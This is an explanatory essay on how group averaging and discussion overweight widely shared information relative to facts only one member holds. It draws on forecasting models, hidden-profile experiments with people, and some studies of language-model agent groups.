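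Cue weight in the mean = (n/N) × b

When a group averages its members' estimates, a cue that every member holds keeps its full weight. In a group of three, a cue that two members hold gets two-thirds of that weight, and a cue that only one member holds gets a third. In a group of fifty, a cue that only one member holds gets a fiftieth.

In a hypothetical group of three, members make an estimate from two equally important cues. All three know cue A, which is favourable (+1), but only Ruth knows cue B, which is unfavourable (−1). Each member gives a weight of 0.6 to every cue they know and 0 to any they don't.

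| | Effect of cue A | Effect of cue B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Second member | +0.6 | none | +0.6 |
| Third member | +0.6 | none | +0.6 |
| Mean of the three | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Full-information estimate | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The cues should cancel, but the mean is +0.4 because cue B has only a third of its proper weight. The median is even further off at +0.6, the same as if nobody had known about cue B. If a second member learned about B, the median would drop to 0. So when a cue's influence jumps as soon as a second member holds it, the cause could be that the group adopts its middle member's figure, not that people trust a fact more once somebody confirms it.

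Researchers disagree about how to describe the mistake. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, proved that the mean of stock analysts' earnings forecasts gives the analysts' common information too much weight relative to their private information. Many people take this to mean that averaging counts shared information too many times. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, calls that explanation not entirely accurate, and the last two rows of the table show why. Cue A has a weight of 0.6 in both the mean and the full-information estimate, and only cue B has the wrong weight.

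Someone who receives the three estimates but not the reasons for them can't raise the weight of what Ruth alone knows without also raising the weight of what everybody knows. Satopää showed that raising both can still make the combined estimate more accurate. Suppose two experts make estimates that vary around zero, and each estimate is the sum of a shared component and a private one of equal importance. The mean of the estimates gives the shared component its correct weight of 1 and each private component a weight of one half. Multiplying the mean by 4/3 raises these weights to 4/3 and 2/3. The shared component now has too much weight, but the expected squared error, measured from the full-information estimate, falls by a third.

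An average also always falls within the range of the estimates it combines, whereas the estimate based on all the information often falls outside that range, as it did for the estate agents' house. In Satopää's example, a patient has a scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan and another sees only the blood test, and each puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, but the mean and the median of the doctors' estimates are both 0.9.

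### When members guess at what they don't know

The two members who had not heard of cue B treated it as zero, which is reasonable if B is good news as often as bad. But an agent who has not seen the loft may know that most old roofs have faults, and lower their estimate a little to allow for them.

Suppose cue B is usually about −0.5 and the two members assume that value. Each of them now estimates +0.3, and the mean falls from +0.4 to +0.2. The estimate is closer to the right answer of 0, but the weight of cue B hasn't changed. If B had been 0 instead of −1, Ruth would have said +0.6, the others would still have said +0.3, and the mean would have been +0.4, so a full unit of difference in B still moves the mean by only 0.2. Sensible guesses keep the group from being too high on average across many cases, but its estimate will still be too high when B is unusually bad and too low when B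 is unusually good.

The guesses can also change the weight of the shared cue. If owners who keep large gardens tend to look after their roofs, B might average +0.5 when A is +1 and −0.5 when A is −1. The two uninformed members will then read cue A as a sign of cue B and estimate +0.9. The mean rises to +0.6, even further from the right answer. Cue A now has a weight of 0.8 in the mean, although it should have 0.6 once B is known. If large gardens instead went with neglected roofs, the weight of A in the mean would fall to 0.4.

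In this example the mean overweights the shared cue, because two members use it as a stand-in for information that the third member has. Satopää's point therefore no longer holds.

### A model of shared and private evidence

Nothing so far explains what determines the weight b. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) presents a model in which b depends on how much evidence each member has. *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) describes the model and tests people on a task that fits it. A coin is biased by an unknown amount, and participants must predict how many heads will come up in 100 flips. Everyone sees the same ten sample flips, and some also each see ten more that nobody else sees.

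In the model, θ is the true value, here the coin's real chance of landing heads. The shared signal s is the share of heads in the m flips that everyone sees. It can also include any opinion about the coin that all members start with, which the model treats as some extra flips. A member's private signal t is the share of heads in the l flips that only he or she sees. Since every flip is equally informative, a sensible member weights the two signals by their numbers of flips:

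Weight on the private signal: w = l / (m + l)

Estimate of a member with a private signal: (1 − w)s + wt

Members without a private signal can only report s. If a proportion p of the group has private signals, those signals have a combined weight of pw in the group's mean and the shared signal has the remaining 1 − pw. The private signals are right on average, so any expected error must come from the shared one. Palley and Soll call this error the shared-information bias:

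Expected bias of the mean = (1 − pw)(s − θ)

Suppose the coin is fair, so θ is 0.5, but seven of the ten shared flips landed heads, so s is 0.7. Each member has also seen ten private flips, and nobody started with an opinion about the coin. Then m and l are both 10, p is 1 and w is 0.5. The expected bias is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the group's mean will tend to be 0.60.

In a group of three whose private flips show four, five and six heads, the members estimate 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, for a mean of 0.60. If they pooled all their flips, they would count 22 heads in 40, or 0.55. The shared flips are a quarter of the 40 and should have a weight of 0.25. In the mean, they have a weight of 0.50, and each private set has a sixth instead of a quarter.

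Here the mean seems to give shared information too much weight in an absolute sense, contrary to what Satopää found. Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting point. We could equally say that the group starts from the shared figure of 0.70, and that its private evidence should lower the estimate by 0.15 but lowers the mean by only 0.10. The rest depends on the kind of evidence. A bad roof and a large garden affect a house's price separately, so learning about the roof doesn't make the garden worth less. Coin flips all measure the same thing, so each new flip makes the earlier ones matter less. Evidence from opinion polls or repeated measurements is more like the coin flips.

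### Why a larger group has the same bias

Each of the three members had seen 20 flips, ten of them shared, and was right to give the shared flips half the weight. No other use of those 20 flips would have given a better estimate on average. But the shared flips are only a quarter of the group's 40, so half is too much weight for them in the group's estimate.

The mean would match full pooling only if each member reported a figure they believed was wrong. In Peker's model, each member would have to give the shared flips a weight of 0.25 and their private flips 0.75. The member who saw four heads believes the answer is 0.55 but would have to report 0.475. In a very large group, members would have to ignore the shared flips altogether.

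Adding members removes some error, because members who happen to see too many heads in their private flips offset those who see too few. The two surplus heads in the shared flips are in everybody's estimate, so they never cancel. The table shows results for the same coin in groups of different sizes, where every member has ten private flips. The random scatter is the standard deviation of the mean due to chance in the private flips.

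| Members | Weight of shared flips in the mean | Weight with full pooling | Expected error of the mean | Expected error with full pooling | Random scatter of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The average estimates of two similar groups of a hundred members are within about one percentage point of each other, but both are wrong by ten points. Anyone who took this consistency as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled.

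Averaging loses a lot of accuracy even if the shared flips are no more misleading than usual. Over many coins, the mean of three members' estimates is as accurate as a single sample of 30 flips, although the three have seen 40 between them. The mean of a hundred members' estimates is about as accurate as a sample of 40, although they have seen 1,010. Adding more members cannot raise this above 40, so three people who pool their flips do at least as well as a crowd of any size that averages its estimates.

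In general, when the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the average of N estimates is only as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For the coins ρ is one half, so the average of even the largest group is no more accurate than that of two independent members with 20 flips each. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of an effective number of estimators to work by Leslie Kish in 1965, and applies it to numerical estimates by AI systems. In the extreme case, members have no private evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that forecasting systems given identical input make nearly identical errors, so averaging them is no better than using one.

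The direction of the bias depends on the shared flips. The mean is too high for this coin because the shared flips were too high. Across many coins, the shared flips will be too high about as often as too low, so the average error will be close to zero. The first part of the breakdown of mean squared error used with the lens model, which compares average levels, would therefore also be close to zero. But a group that estimates only one quantity has no other errors to offset the one it makes.

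More shared evidence can make the mean less accurate while making every member more accurate. If each person in a huge crowd has seen ten private coin flips and no shared ones, their individual estimates will be poor, but the mean will be almost exactly right. If they all then see the same ten additional flips, each person's evidence doubles, but the mean becomes no better than a sample of 40 flips. Ten shared flips reduce the mean's accuracy the most here because they are as informative as each member's private ones. Shared flips beyond ten improve the mean, and with 40 it is about as good as a sample of 62.

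Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. They tracked what users viewed before forecasting. Those who viewed more public information gave less weight to their private information. Their individual forecasts improved, but the consensus forecast got worse because less private information went into it.

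Adding members who have no private evidence increases the bias. If ninety people who have seen only the shared flips join ten who also have private flips, p falls from 1 to 0.1 and the expected error of the mean rises from 0.10 to 0.19. Excluding the ninety would bring the error back to 0.10 but no lower, since the informed members rely on the shared flips too. If nobody has private flips, the expected error is 0.20, the largest possible, but none of this error comes from averaging, because the group has only ten flips and the mean makes full use of them.

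Satopää makes a similar point about the best-known success of averaging, a 1906 country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their mean was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. As with the beans in a jar, everyone saw the same thing, so averaging had little unshared information to lose. It removed the errors people made in reading the evidence. The shared evidence still has to be accurate, because a crowd looking at a photograph that made the ox seem heavier would have confidently guessed too high.

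Experiments with real people and coins fit the model reasonably well. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2025) reports results from Palley and Soll's experiments, which had between 46 and 125 judges. When every judge had private flips, the typical error of the mean was 7.5 points on a scale of 100. When some judges had seen only the shared flips, it was 12.8 points. The formula implies a larger error in the second case, but the two experiments used different coins, so the size of the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect. Averaging across groups this large should also have removed most of the luck in the private flips.

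### What the model assumes

The bias formula depends on linear updating, which means that a member's best estimate is a weighted average of the signals. Palley and Soll show that this is exactly right for a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution and known spread, for a count of successes such as heads, and for one kind of positive quantity with a lopsided distribution. It fails when one piece of evidence changes the meaning of another, as when the buyer plans to demolish the house. It also fails for the two doctors' results, which reinforce each other, but the same reasoning applies to evidence of that sort after probabilities are converted to log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up.

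People also bring opinions that the experimenter did not give them. In Palley and Soll's first study, answers tended towards 50 heads in 100, probably because some participants expected coins to be fair. An expectation that many members share works like additional shared flips. Expecting a fair coin would improve the estimate for the fair coin above but worsen it for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

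Private signals must also be independent of one another. Two analysts may each think they found something independently when both got it from the same supplier. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) handles such overlaps by allowing a separate piece of information for every possible subset of the members. A group of three can have three private pieces, three each held by a different pair, and one held by all three members. The n/N rule still gives the weight of each piece in the mean, provided that the pieces add together and members ignore those they lack. But adding members no longer removes all the error that comes from unshared information. If a fifth of a large group relies on the same faulty report, a fifth will still rely on it after the group doubles.

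The third requirement is that members report what they honestly believe and weight their evidence sensibly. In Peker's coin task, participants paid for their own accuracy were, on average, within a third of a point of the estimate that gives both sets of flips equal weight, though individuals varied considerably more. When Peker instead paid participants for the accuracy of their group's average, they shifted their estimates towards their private flips, but mostly by less than the model recommends. Palley and Soll leave the reports honest and correct the average afterwards, using each member's forecast of the others' average estimate, called a peer prediction.

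People whose careers depend on their forecasts may not behave like the participants in the coin task. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts forecasting company earnings gave their private information more weight than was efficient. The paper attributes this more to incentives than to errors of reasoning. Overweighting private information makes an individual forecast worse, but it can bring the mean closer to the full-information estimate by restoring some of the weight that private information loses in averaging. The analysts overweighted their private information most when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus, and may have underweighted it when their forecasts were less favourable, so a mean of such forecasts would probably reflect private good news more fully than private bad news.

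## What discussion adds to the weight of shared information

If Ruth's group never meets and somebody averages its three predictions, Carl's missed lectures, which only Ruth knows about, get a third of the weight they should. A meeting lets Ruth tell the other two. How much the meeting helps depends on whether she mentions the lectures and what the others do with the information.

### Why shared facts come up more often

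In 1987 Stasser and Titus built a model on the idea that a fact has more chances of coming up when more people know it. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability q, independently of the others. The group misses the fact only if all n members who know it keep quiet, and the probability of that is (1 − q)ⁿ. So:

Chance that the group hears the fact = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Members who know the fact | Chance if q = 0.3 | Chance if q = 0.21 |
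|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 38% |
| 3 | 66% | 51% |
| 6 | 88% | 76% |

Nobody in this model prefers shared facts or hides anything. The advantage comes from counting, as it did with averaging.

Stasser, Taylor and Hanna tested the model in 1989 with groups of three and six. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons (2005) report in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* that six-person groups required to discuss three options for 15 minutes before trying to decide mentioned 70% of the facts that all six members had read and 21% of the facts that only one had read. If a lone holder mentions a fact 21% of the time, the formula gives 76% for a fact with six holders, close to the observed 70%. In a group of three, the same q would give 51%, so shared facts should have a smaller advantage there, though q may be higher because each person has more time to speak.

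The formula probably overshoots because facts differ in how memorable they are. If half the facts have a q of 0.10 and the other half 0.32, lone holders still mention 21% of them on average, but a group of six mentions only 68% of the shared ones.

The tendency appears in professionals as well as students. In *Diagnosing groups* (1996), Larson, Christensen and colleagues gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases. The teams were more likely to discuss shared information than unshared information, and they raised it earlier. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), a meta-analysis of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups with hidden profiles gave much more discussion time to shared information, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations.

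Outside the laboratory, though, groups may discuss a fact because it interested their members in the first place, rather than because many of them know it. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons studied business executives on a leadership course who were choosing a president for a division of a fictional company. Every executive could open every item in the candidates' files, but nobody had time to read them all, so a fact became shared only if everyone in the group chose to read it. The groups again mentioned shared facts most and unshared facts least. But a fact's popularity among the executives in general predicted both how many members of a group had read it and whether the group discussed it.

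The sampling formula also covers only the first mention of a fact. Groups were more likely to repeat shared facts than unshared ones in both the study by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna and the study of physicians. By the formula's logic, they should repeat both equally often, because once Ruth has told the others about the lectures, all three know and any of them could bring the lectures up again. Among the executives, the number of members who had read a fact predicted whether the group repeated it, and repetition predicted whether the fact reached the group's written summary.

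Memory is part of the reason discussion adds to the weight of shared information. In *Recalling shared vs. unshared information mentioned during group discussion* (Larson and Harmon, 2007), students in groups of four listened to one another describe facts, half of which they had already read. Afterwards they remembered the facts they had read better than the ones they had only heard. Members may also be cautious about mentioning something only they have read, because nobody else can confirm that they remember it correctly. Abele and colleagues cite an experiment by Parks and Cowlin in which groups mentioned more unshared information when members could consult the written material during the meeting.

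### From hearing a fact to using it

Even if Ruth mentions the lectures, the others may lower their predictions by less than the 12 points she subtracts. Chernyshenko and colleagues (2003) proposed a differential cue weighting model of how members judge after a discussion. In this model, an unshared cue can weigh as much as a shared one, but only for the member who contributed it.

A small extension of the averaging formula shows how mention and acceptance combine. Let p be the chance that the group hears the fact, and let h be the fraction of its proper weight that listeners then give it. If the members revise their figures and the group averages them, the fact's expected weight is:

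Cue weight after discussion = b × [n/N + (1 − n/N) × p × h]

As before, b is the weight the fact has for a member who holds it, and n of the group's N members hold it at the start. For Carl's lectures, b is 12 points, N is 3 and n is 1. The table shows how many points the group lowers its estimate by, on average.

| | Listeners give the fact a quarter of its weight | Half | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
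| Ruth mentions it 30% of the time | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Ruth always mentions it | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Without any discussion, the group would take off 4 points. Neither full disclosure nor complete trust would increase that much on its own. If listeners ignore the fact, so that h is zero, the group still takes off 4 points however often Ruth mentions it. A group could therefore talk about everything and still produce the pattern that Gigone and Hastie found in 1993, when the members' prior judgments accounted for the common knowledge effect.

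Good evidence that listeners discount what they hear comes from studies of choices rather than numerical estimates. *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) reports an experiment in which 120 students read about two job candidates and recorded a preference. Each student then received what looked like the information sheets of three fellow group members. Together the sheets showed that the other candidate was better. Every student now had all the facts, but they tended to judge new facts more favourably when those facts supported their original choice.

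The experimenters also told some students, falsely, that two of the other three agreed with them, and told others that all three disagreed. The students who thought they were in the majority judged unshared facts in a more biased way and were less likely to switch to the better candidate. The feedback did not affect ratings of shared facts in this way. If estimates work similarly, Ruth will have a hard time changing the minds of the two people who don't know about the lectures, because they both predict 80 and so find themselves in the majority. When one member holds an important fact, the others will often agree with each other because they don't know it.

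### How discussion could increase the effect

Every figure in the table is above 4. Hearing about the lectures can only move the listeners towards Ruth, and mentioning the entrance-test score changes nothing because everyone already knows it. So a tendency to mention shared facts doesn't by itself make the common knowledge effect larger than it would be in an average, but only limits how much the meeting reduces the effect.

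Discussion would make things worse only if members changed how they weigh facts they already know or how much they defer to one another. Repetition might change how they weigh facts. If members keep bringing up the entrance test, all three may come to treat it as more important than they did when they made their own predictions.

The second could follow from an effect that Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman demonstrated in three experiments in *Mutual Enhancement* (1999). People rated themselves and their partners as more competent when they exchanged information that both already had. One experiment showed that this did not depend on how much participants liked their partners or thought they had similar opinions. In another, the effect appeared in pairs who talked face to face. A summary by the National Communication Association describes how the effect could reinforce itself. When someone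 mentions a shared fact, the others can nod and say that they know it too, which encourages people to repeat it. An unshared fact tends to get a cooler reception because nobody else can confirm it.

If looking competent brings influence, members who know what everybody knows will gain influence at the expense of members like Ruth. Suppose her prediction counts for a fifth of the group's figure instead of a third. The missed lectures then lower the estimate by only 2.4 points, and the group predicts 77.6 for Carl. Without meeting, the group could have averaged its members' predictions and got 76, which is closer to the full-information estimate of 68.

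Something like this may have happened among the executives. Those whose information overlapped most with the rest of their group's, whom Abele and colleagues call cognitively central, had more influence than those whose information overlapped least. But the executives had chosen what to read, so the central members may have had more influence because they had picked the most useful files.

The mediation test could also miss this kind of influence. If Ruth repeatedly had the least overlap with the other members, the second regression would give her judgments a low weight but show no separate effect of how many members held each cue, even though the group was neglecting what she knew.

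Experiments on language models can isolate the effect of knowing how many others hold a fact. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, a model chose among three options after reading notes from a discussion between four AI agents. The notes labelled each fact with the names of the agents who had stated it. When the shared facts favoured a wrong option, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, and so did shuffling them among the facts. The facts were the same, so the labels must have been adding weight. The experimenters had given the shared facts to all four agents, so four names beside a fact were no better evidence than one.

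Whether people do this when they estimate a number is a separate question. Human members rarely have a list of who knew what.

### Does discussing unshared facts improve accuracy?

*The Role of Information Exchange in Predicting Group Accuracy* (Lavery, Franz and colleagues, 1999) reports the most direct test with numerical estimates. Thirty-nine groups of three judged how likely each of 36 invented high-school dropouts was to return to school. The experimenters gave all three members some of the nine pieces of information about each dropout and divided the rest among them.

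Lavery and colleagues also varied whether the members' own information was misleading. Before the discussion, members would tend to make inaccurate judgments in hidden-profile cases and accurate ones in what the researchers called manifest-profile cases. Accuracy meant closeness to the full-information estimate, so the design didn't depend on whether any real dropout went back to school.

Groups that discussed more unshared information were no more accurate on the hidden-profile cases, where members needed that information most and pooling it should have helped. A group's accuracy depended instead on how accurate its members had been before they met. Lavery and colleagues concluded that the vital role of discussion was to combine the members' judgments into a figure they could all accept, not to exchange information.

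This fits the grades experiment well. Gigone and Hastie could not tell from their regressions whether groups never mentioned the unshared facts or mentioned them to no effect. Lavery and colleagues measured how much unshared information each group discussed and detected no gain in groups that discussed more of it.

By contrast, Winquist and Larson's experiment on the teaching award, published a year earlier, found that discussing unshared information improved decisions. Differences between laboratories or in group size can't easily explain the conflict, because Winquist and Larson also worked on the dropout study and both experiments used groups of three. Both experiments did find that members' opinions before the meeting affected how well the group did.

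One difference is that the award groups made a choice rather than an estimate. As with the estate agents' house, a single unshared fact can correct a wrong choice but remove only part of the error in an estimate. An experimenter could easily miss that partial improvement among the ordinary differences between groups, so the same discussion might appear to help only when groups make a choice.

Listeners can also use new information more easily when making a choice than when estimating a number. If they hear that a professor stays late to help students, they only have to see that this favours the professor. But someone making an estimate who hears that a dropout has found a job must decide whether to change their figure by 5 points or 20. When they can't tell, it is natural to leave the figure almost unchanged.

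Time may also have mattered, because the award groups had one decision to make and the dropout groups had 36. In a two-hour session, 36 cases would leave 200 seconds for each, which is enough to compare three numbers but hardly enough to go through nine facts. Compromising between the numbers may have been a sensible way to get through the list. Of these explanations, this would be the simplest to test, by giving some groups all 36 dropouts and others only two or three.

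The wider literature suggests that groups that share more information usually perform better. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch put the correlation at 0.42 overall, after correcting for unreliable measurement. It was 0.50 when researchers measured the discussion of unshared information and 0.32 when they measured how openly a team communicated in general. A correlation of 0.50 means that variation in sharing is associated with a quarter of the variation in performance. Ability could explain some of this association, since capable groups may both share more and decide better.

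The link also depends on the task. Psychologists call a task intellective if members can demonstrate that an answer is right, and otherwise judgmental.

| Type of task | Correlation between sharing and performance | Number of correlations combined |
|---|---|---|
| Intellective, hidden profile | 0.53 | 23 |
| Judgmental, hidden profile | 0.36 | 5 |
| Intellective, no hidden profile | 0.36 | 4 |
| Judgmental, no hidden profile | 0.37 | 4 |

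Estimating a dropout's chances is most like the tasks in the second row. That row is based on only five correlations, and its margin of error overlaps with the first row's, so the apparent drop from 0.53 may not be real. In hidden-profile studies, discussion also seems to be skewed towards shared information even more on judgmental tasks like this one than on intellective ones, although that comparison also relies on a handful of studies.

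These figures also make the result on dropouts less surprising. The average correlation in the second row was 0.32 before the correction for unreliable measurement. With 39 groups, a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so an experiment of that size would miss a link of average strength about half the time. Lavery and colleagues' finding is good evidence against a strong link between discussing unshared facts and accurate estimates, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

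Discussion can improve some numerical estimates, and *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) presents a simple model of how. For example, a member who notices that a colleague has misread a table improves the group's figure without adding any fact the others lacked.

### When a group shares the same mistake

Members can also start with the same mistaken expectation, and then have nothing to pool that would correct it. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, studied this by putting 600 people into groups of four and having each person estimate the temperature of a room 25 times. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, though they had been told it might not be. The true temperature was between 50 and 250, with no unit given, so the reading was often higher than anyone would expect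 in a room. Most of the first-round errors were underestimates.

From the second round on, members could also see one another's previous estimates. If four people all start too low, these estimates seem to confirm that the thermometer is wrong. A group's shared low starting point predicted its later error. Although the correct answer was on the screen, the members' shared expectation acted like the misleading coin flips that everyone sees.

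The experimenters also added small random errors to the estimates that members saw. In some groups, each person saw a different error, as when one listener mishears a figure. In others, the experimenters altered an estimate before anyone saw it, so the same wrong figure could reach all three other members. Groups with these shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value, although people followed their peers no more strongly. As with shared evidence, one error seen by three people does not partly cancel the way three separate errors do, so in a group of four, sharing triples the variance that the errors add to the group's average.

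This experiment shows how discussion can create new shared information, including false information. A wrong figure that one member reads out to a whole committee may affect its estimate more than several figures that members misread on their own. The experiment can't show how discussion changes cue weights, because nobody in it exchanged facts. Salahshour and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents, which became less confident when the messages were noisy but didn't show the human tendency to start low or the same vulnerability to errors that everyone saw.

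### Groups of language models

Most experiments on AI groups with divided information have had the groups choose between options rather than estimate numbers. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 language models on 65 hidden profiles, usually in groups of four copies of the same model. After discussion, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single models that received all the facts.

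In one task, the agents must decide where to evacuate a town. Everyone knows about a bridge leading west, a tunnel leading east and a mudslide on the walking trails to a hill in the north. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only someone who knows both facts can see that the bridge will flood. A similar pair of facts rules out the tunnel. An agent who knows only one fact in a pair has little reason to mention it, so q may be lowest for the facts that matter most in combination.

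Li and colleagues compared the model GPT-4.1 with human groups on this task and two others. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% afterwards, and 60.4% when they had all the information from the start. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between the first and last of these figures. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3% of the time in the same conditions, so discussion closed less than a third of its gap.

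To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, the experimenters made every agent state everything it knew in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. In the formula above, the main problem for these models was therefore p, not h. By contrast, the students in the experiment on job candidates had all the facts and still favoured their first choice, perhaps because they had committed to it before the new facts arrived. Similarly, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* reports that human groups with an AI facilitator shared more information but were no more likely to choose the best option, though much of their information remained unshared.

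Larger groups of agents also tended to gain less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. This would be expected if shared facts have more chances to come up in larger groups. But the decline was uneven, and groups of different sizes worked on different tasks. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest ones. Among the models tested, those that reasoned better alone did not reliably pool information better.

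Chu and Shen (2026) tested AI groups on probabilities in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, and their work bears most directly on panels that produce a number. One agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one the customer received. When asked for the probability that the two match, each will correctly say 50%, whatever it has seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these figures, but they can settle the question if each says which connector it knows about.

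Here neither agent's fact affects its own judgment, so no average of the judgments can reflect either fact. Chu and Shen tested a more complicated version with 60 combinations of orders and products. When the agents reported only probabilities, even a formula that corrected for shared evidence got only 44 of the 60 right. When the agents passed on the specifications, a model that read them got all 60 right. The two main models in the test had reported their probabilities exactly, so better individual forecasts would not have helped.

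In a different task, three agents each had a separate sensor reading about the same machine, and reporting only probabilities lost no information. The readings were independent given the machine's true state, and the same formula recovered the full-information probability in every case. Members who exchange only their figures can therefore do as well as members who exchange their evidence, if the evidence is independent in this way and whoever combines the figures knows what information the members had in common. As with the two doctors, a simple average would still not recover the full-information probability.

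## When widely held information deserves more weight

A fact that several people have checked is more likely to be right than one person's report, so a sensible group would give it more weight. If only Ruth says that a student skipped lectures, she may have misread the attendance record or remembered another student's. If the other two members had read it too, they could have corrected her. The full-information estimate treats every cue as true, so by that standard the group makes a mistake if it takes off 12 points when all three members know about the skipped lectures but fewer when only Ruth knows.

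### How much one person's report should count

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ruth is wrong and Carl attended. The group should then subtract 70% of the 12 points, or 8.4, and predict 71.6 instead of 68. The risk of a mistake justifies reducing the adjustment by 3.6 points, but averaging reduces it by 8, to only 4. Averaging would be right only if Ruth's report had a 67% chance of being wrong.

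This assumes that Ruth treats her own report as certain. If she allows for the 30% risk that it is wrong and lowers her estimate by 8.4 points, the group's average falls by 2.8. The group has then discounted her report twice, once because she might be wrong and once because the other two hadn't read the record.

Reports that several people share can be wrong too. Suppose two or three members read the record separately, each reading has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the group has no other clue about Carl's attendance. Three readers will all be right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, they have a 93% chance of being right. The table compares what the group should take off with what the average takes off if each reader trusts their own reading.

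| Members who read the record and agree that Carl skipped | Chance that he did | Points the group should take off | Points the average takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 8.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 84% | 10.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 93% | 11.1 | 12 |

Some common knowledge effect is justified in this case. But the unshared report should get about three-quarters as much weight as the shared one, and averaging gives it only a third as much.

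### Mistakes that nobody else can correct

In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes measured how often people make such mistakes and how the mistakes affect a group's choice. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates in hidden profiles modelled on the mock election. The students earned money for the elected candidate's good traits and lost some for the bad ones, so they all wanted the same result. Groups elected the best candidate in all 12 elections when members could keep their information sheets during the meeting, but in only 2 of 18 when they had to rely on memory.

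Each student in these elections had read about 30 traits, and those without their sheets could correctly recall only a third of them. The experimenters therefore ran a second experiment with 12 traits per student, and students recalled 85% correctly and 13% incorrectly. The groups found the best candidate 35% of the time, but would have done so about 78% of the time if they had pooled everything their members correctly remembered.

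Checklists that the groups filled in as they talked showed that they corrected 124 of 141 mistakes about shared traits, usually because other members remembered better. Nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared trait. Since the shared traits favoured the wrong candidate, the corrections mostly helped that candidate. Lightle and colleagues estimated that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they had corrected unshared traits at the same rate. The lack of those corrections accounts for just under half of the failures. Members' tendency to forget bad things about their favourite lowered the success rate by at most 5.5 percentage points.

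Biased discussion seems to have mattered little. In 93% of the elections, the group chose the candidate who scored highest, or tied for highest, on its own checklist, and 60% of the checklists were complete. These groups shared what they thought they knew and acted on it. Groups may also spend some of their time on shared facts because they need to sort out conflicting memories. That time would be wasted only if everybody remembered perfectly.

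Honest mistakes and bias are harder to separate than these estimates suggest. Students misremembered 16.5% of the neutral or bad information about their favourite as better than it was, compared with 7.3% for the other candidates. So some of the mistakes that groups failed to correct were biased.

The results also don't justify giving unshared facts very little weight. About 13% of the traits that students wrote down were wrong, so by the same reasoning as for Carl, an unshared trait deserved nearly nine-tenths of its full weight. Unshared cues lose weight in averaging even when everyone's memory is perfect, so faulty memory can't explain that loss, though it can explain why a meeting fails to restore the weight.

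### Many readers of one source

Having three people read the attendance record protects the group only against misreading. If the lecturer ticked the wrong name, all three will read the same error and agree on it. Suppose they read perfectly and the 30% risk of error lies entirely in the record. Their agreement then adds nothing, and the group should take off 8.4 points whether one of them has read it or all three have. If they all trust the record, averaging gives it too much weight when all three have read it, taking off 12 points, and too little when only one has, taking off 4.

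This limits how well the reliability argument can justify the weight groups gave to shared information in many laboratory experiments. In the mock election, for example, the experimenters wrote each item once and gave copies to everyone. Four people who had read the same item could check one another's memory of it, but they had not each observed the candidate.

People often miss this distinction. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments showing this, with 240 online participants each. In the first experiment, one group read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one predicting that it would not. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly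 they agreed that the economy would improve.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were than those of people who had read one article on each side. It leaves out the fourth experiment, which began with a question about sources.

| Subject of the articles or essays | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| A Swedish tax proposal, in student essays | +12 | +11 |
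| Japan's economy, with participants asked to identify the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
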